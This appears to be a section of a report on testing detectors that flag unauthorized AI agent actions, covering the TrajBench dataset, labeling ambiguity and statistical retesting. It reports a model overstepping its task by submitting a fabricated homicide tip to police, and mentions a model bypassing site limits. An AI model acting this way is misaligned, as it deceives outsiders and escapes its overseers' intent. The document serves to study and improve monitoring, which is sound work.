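TrajBench is one of the larger public sets of agent traces for training and testing detectors, with 63,484 examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built it from successful demonstrations in an older collection called AgentBank. They changed one step of each demonstration and had a language model write the rest of the trace to follow from the change. The changes produce three kinds of anomaly in roughly equal numbers:

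- **Task failure:** The agent reasons badly, or calls the wrong tool or uses invalid arguments.
- **Process inefficiency:** The agent reaches the same outcome with unnecessary steps, such as a loop or a detour.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** The agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

Each altered trace is paired with its original, which controls for the task but not for trace length, because a loop or detour always makes the altered version longer. The language model's endings may also differ in style from the original demonstrations, and a detector could learn to recognize that style.

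The labels record whether the agent worked correctly and efficiently, but no separate label records whether the work was authorized. Version B would fit under inefficiency. So would version D, because the agent could have built the same new customer system in a shorter trace, without the 300 outside copies. An agent that harmlessly checked 300 records twice would get the same label. An agent that followed a false ticket and carried out a theft efficiently might be labeled normal.

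TrajBench is also of little use for testing how a detector handles legitimate bulk work or new kinds of task. Its five domains are reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments, and none is an obvious source of jobs like migrating 12,000 records. Liu and colleagues held back 10% of the examples from each of the 13 tasks for the test set, so a detector is trained and tested on the same tasks. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with 96.2% of the anomaly categories, which is good evidence that the labels match the changes, but the changes weren't meant to represent unauthorized work. TrajBench was built for finding mistakes so that an agent can go back and retry, and its labels seem reasonable for that purpose.

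Other test sets share some of these problems, including the artificial bad steps used to test Trajectory Guard and the simulated insiders in the CERT dataset. Abbasi and colleagues tested the legitimate half more carefully by including harmless sessions chosen to be difficult, although a difficult session need not be a large one. Yang and colleagues came closer to a matched pair by resubmitting the same recorded actions and changing only the information given to the permission checker. They did not change whether the action was allowed, which the crossed tickets do.

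### A false tip to the police

Some harmful actions hardly change an agent's activity. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

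According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police department called the delay unacceptable. Its website had marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the police tip, but the impact was small largely because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control.

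A volume alarm would have missed the harm, because the model caused it by submitting a single form. An alarm for new websites would not have helped either, because the job sent the model to random pages and nearly every website it visited would have been new. A detector would have needed to recognize the type of action (submitting a factual claim to a real organization) and check whether the job called for it.

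A matched pair of cases can test whether a detector separates new work from misbehavior. In one, the user asks the agent to fill in a form and submit it. In the other, the user asks it to fill in the form and stop. Both traces end with a submission. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a similar incident, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first.

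Other harm has gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, about seven months after it happened in January 2026. Faster detection can't undo an action that takes one call, but a warning on July 19 would have let the police delete the tip before anyone could act on it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that it will restore access only if its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The amount of testing needed depends on what "reliably" means. To show with 95% confidence that the monitoring misses fewer than one case in 20, Anthropic would need to plant 59 cases and catch them all. For one in 100, it would need to catch all of 299. Each planted case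 would have to be as small as the real one, which was a single bad form in a long run of harmless work.

### Labeling unclear requests

The police tip also shows why labeling can be difficult. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On a literal reading, the model stayed within its instructions. Most people would still say that nobody had authorized it to lie to the police, and a standing rule against deceiving outsiders would make the tip a clear violation.

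Many requests have no such rule behind them. If someone asks an agent to "tidy up the customer list", deleting duplicates might be what they want or a serious mistake. It's best to ask the requester, ideally before the agent starts, because people who have seen a bad result may remember their request as narrower than it was. When that isn't possible, two people can label the case separately, without knowing the detector's output, and use a third label, "unclear", if the request doesn't settle it.

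The operator should then calculate the results with and without the unclear cases. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 50 clearly unauthorized actions and also allows 10 unclear ones. Its miss rate is 20% if the unclear cases are excluded and 33% if they all count as misbehavior. Pausing an unclear action to check with the requester is probably right, so the operator should count those pauses separately from false alarms.

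Labelers can agree and still be wrong when they all lack the same information. In Gurram's study, three people labeled 100 runs and agreed on 91. Gurram then checked 18 cases in which their majority disagreed with an automatic check. The tool results supported the automatic check in 16 cases and the people in none, with two unclear. The labelers had seen only a description of each task. Likewise, two reviewers who see the migration ticket but no list of destinations will probably agree that version D is fine.

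Answer keys need checking too. In 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the stored sequence of correct calls contradicted the request the agent received. One cause was that the task-writing software randomly selected details such as dates for the request, then selected them again for the answer key. A similar error could easily spoil a matched-pair test, for example if the software changed the destination on a ticket but not the label.

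### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can make an old test result useless, even if the detector hasn't changed. Gurram's first version of the agent software didn't show the model which arguments each tool accepted, so the model made many malformed calls. This defect produced the monitor's only useful signal. Once the software showed the arguments, malformed calls largely disappeared, the monitor's rule about tool errors fired on only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random withholding.

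After changing the detector, the operator needs to replay the old pairs to see whether it has become better or worse. If the agent has changed, the operator also needs to run the new version on the test tasks and label the new traces, because the agent may now misbehave in ways that the old recordings don't contain.

Small differences between versions of a detector may be due to chance. Suppose a new detector misses 5 of 52 cases and the old one missed 9. If the new one catches 6 cases that the old one missed but misses 2 that the old one caught, their results differ on only those 8 cases. Eight flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 2 about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. Running each version several times helps show how much its verdicts vary, but repeating the same 52 cases can't replace a larger and more varied set.
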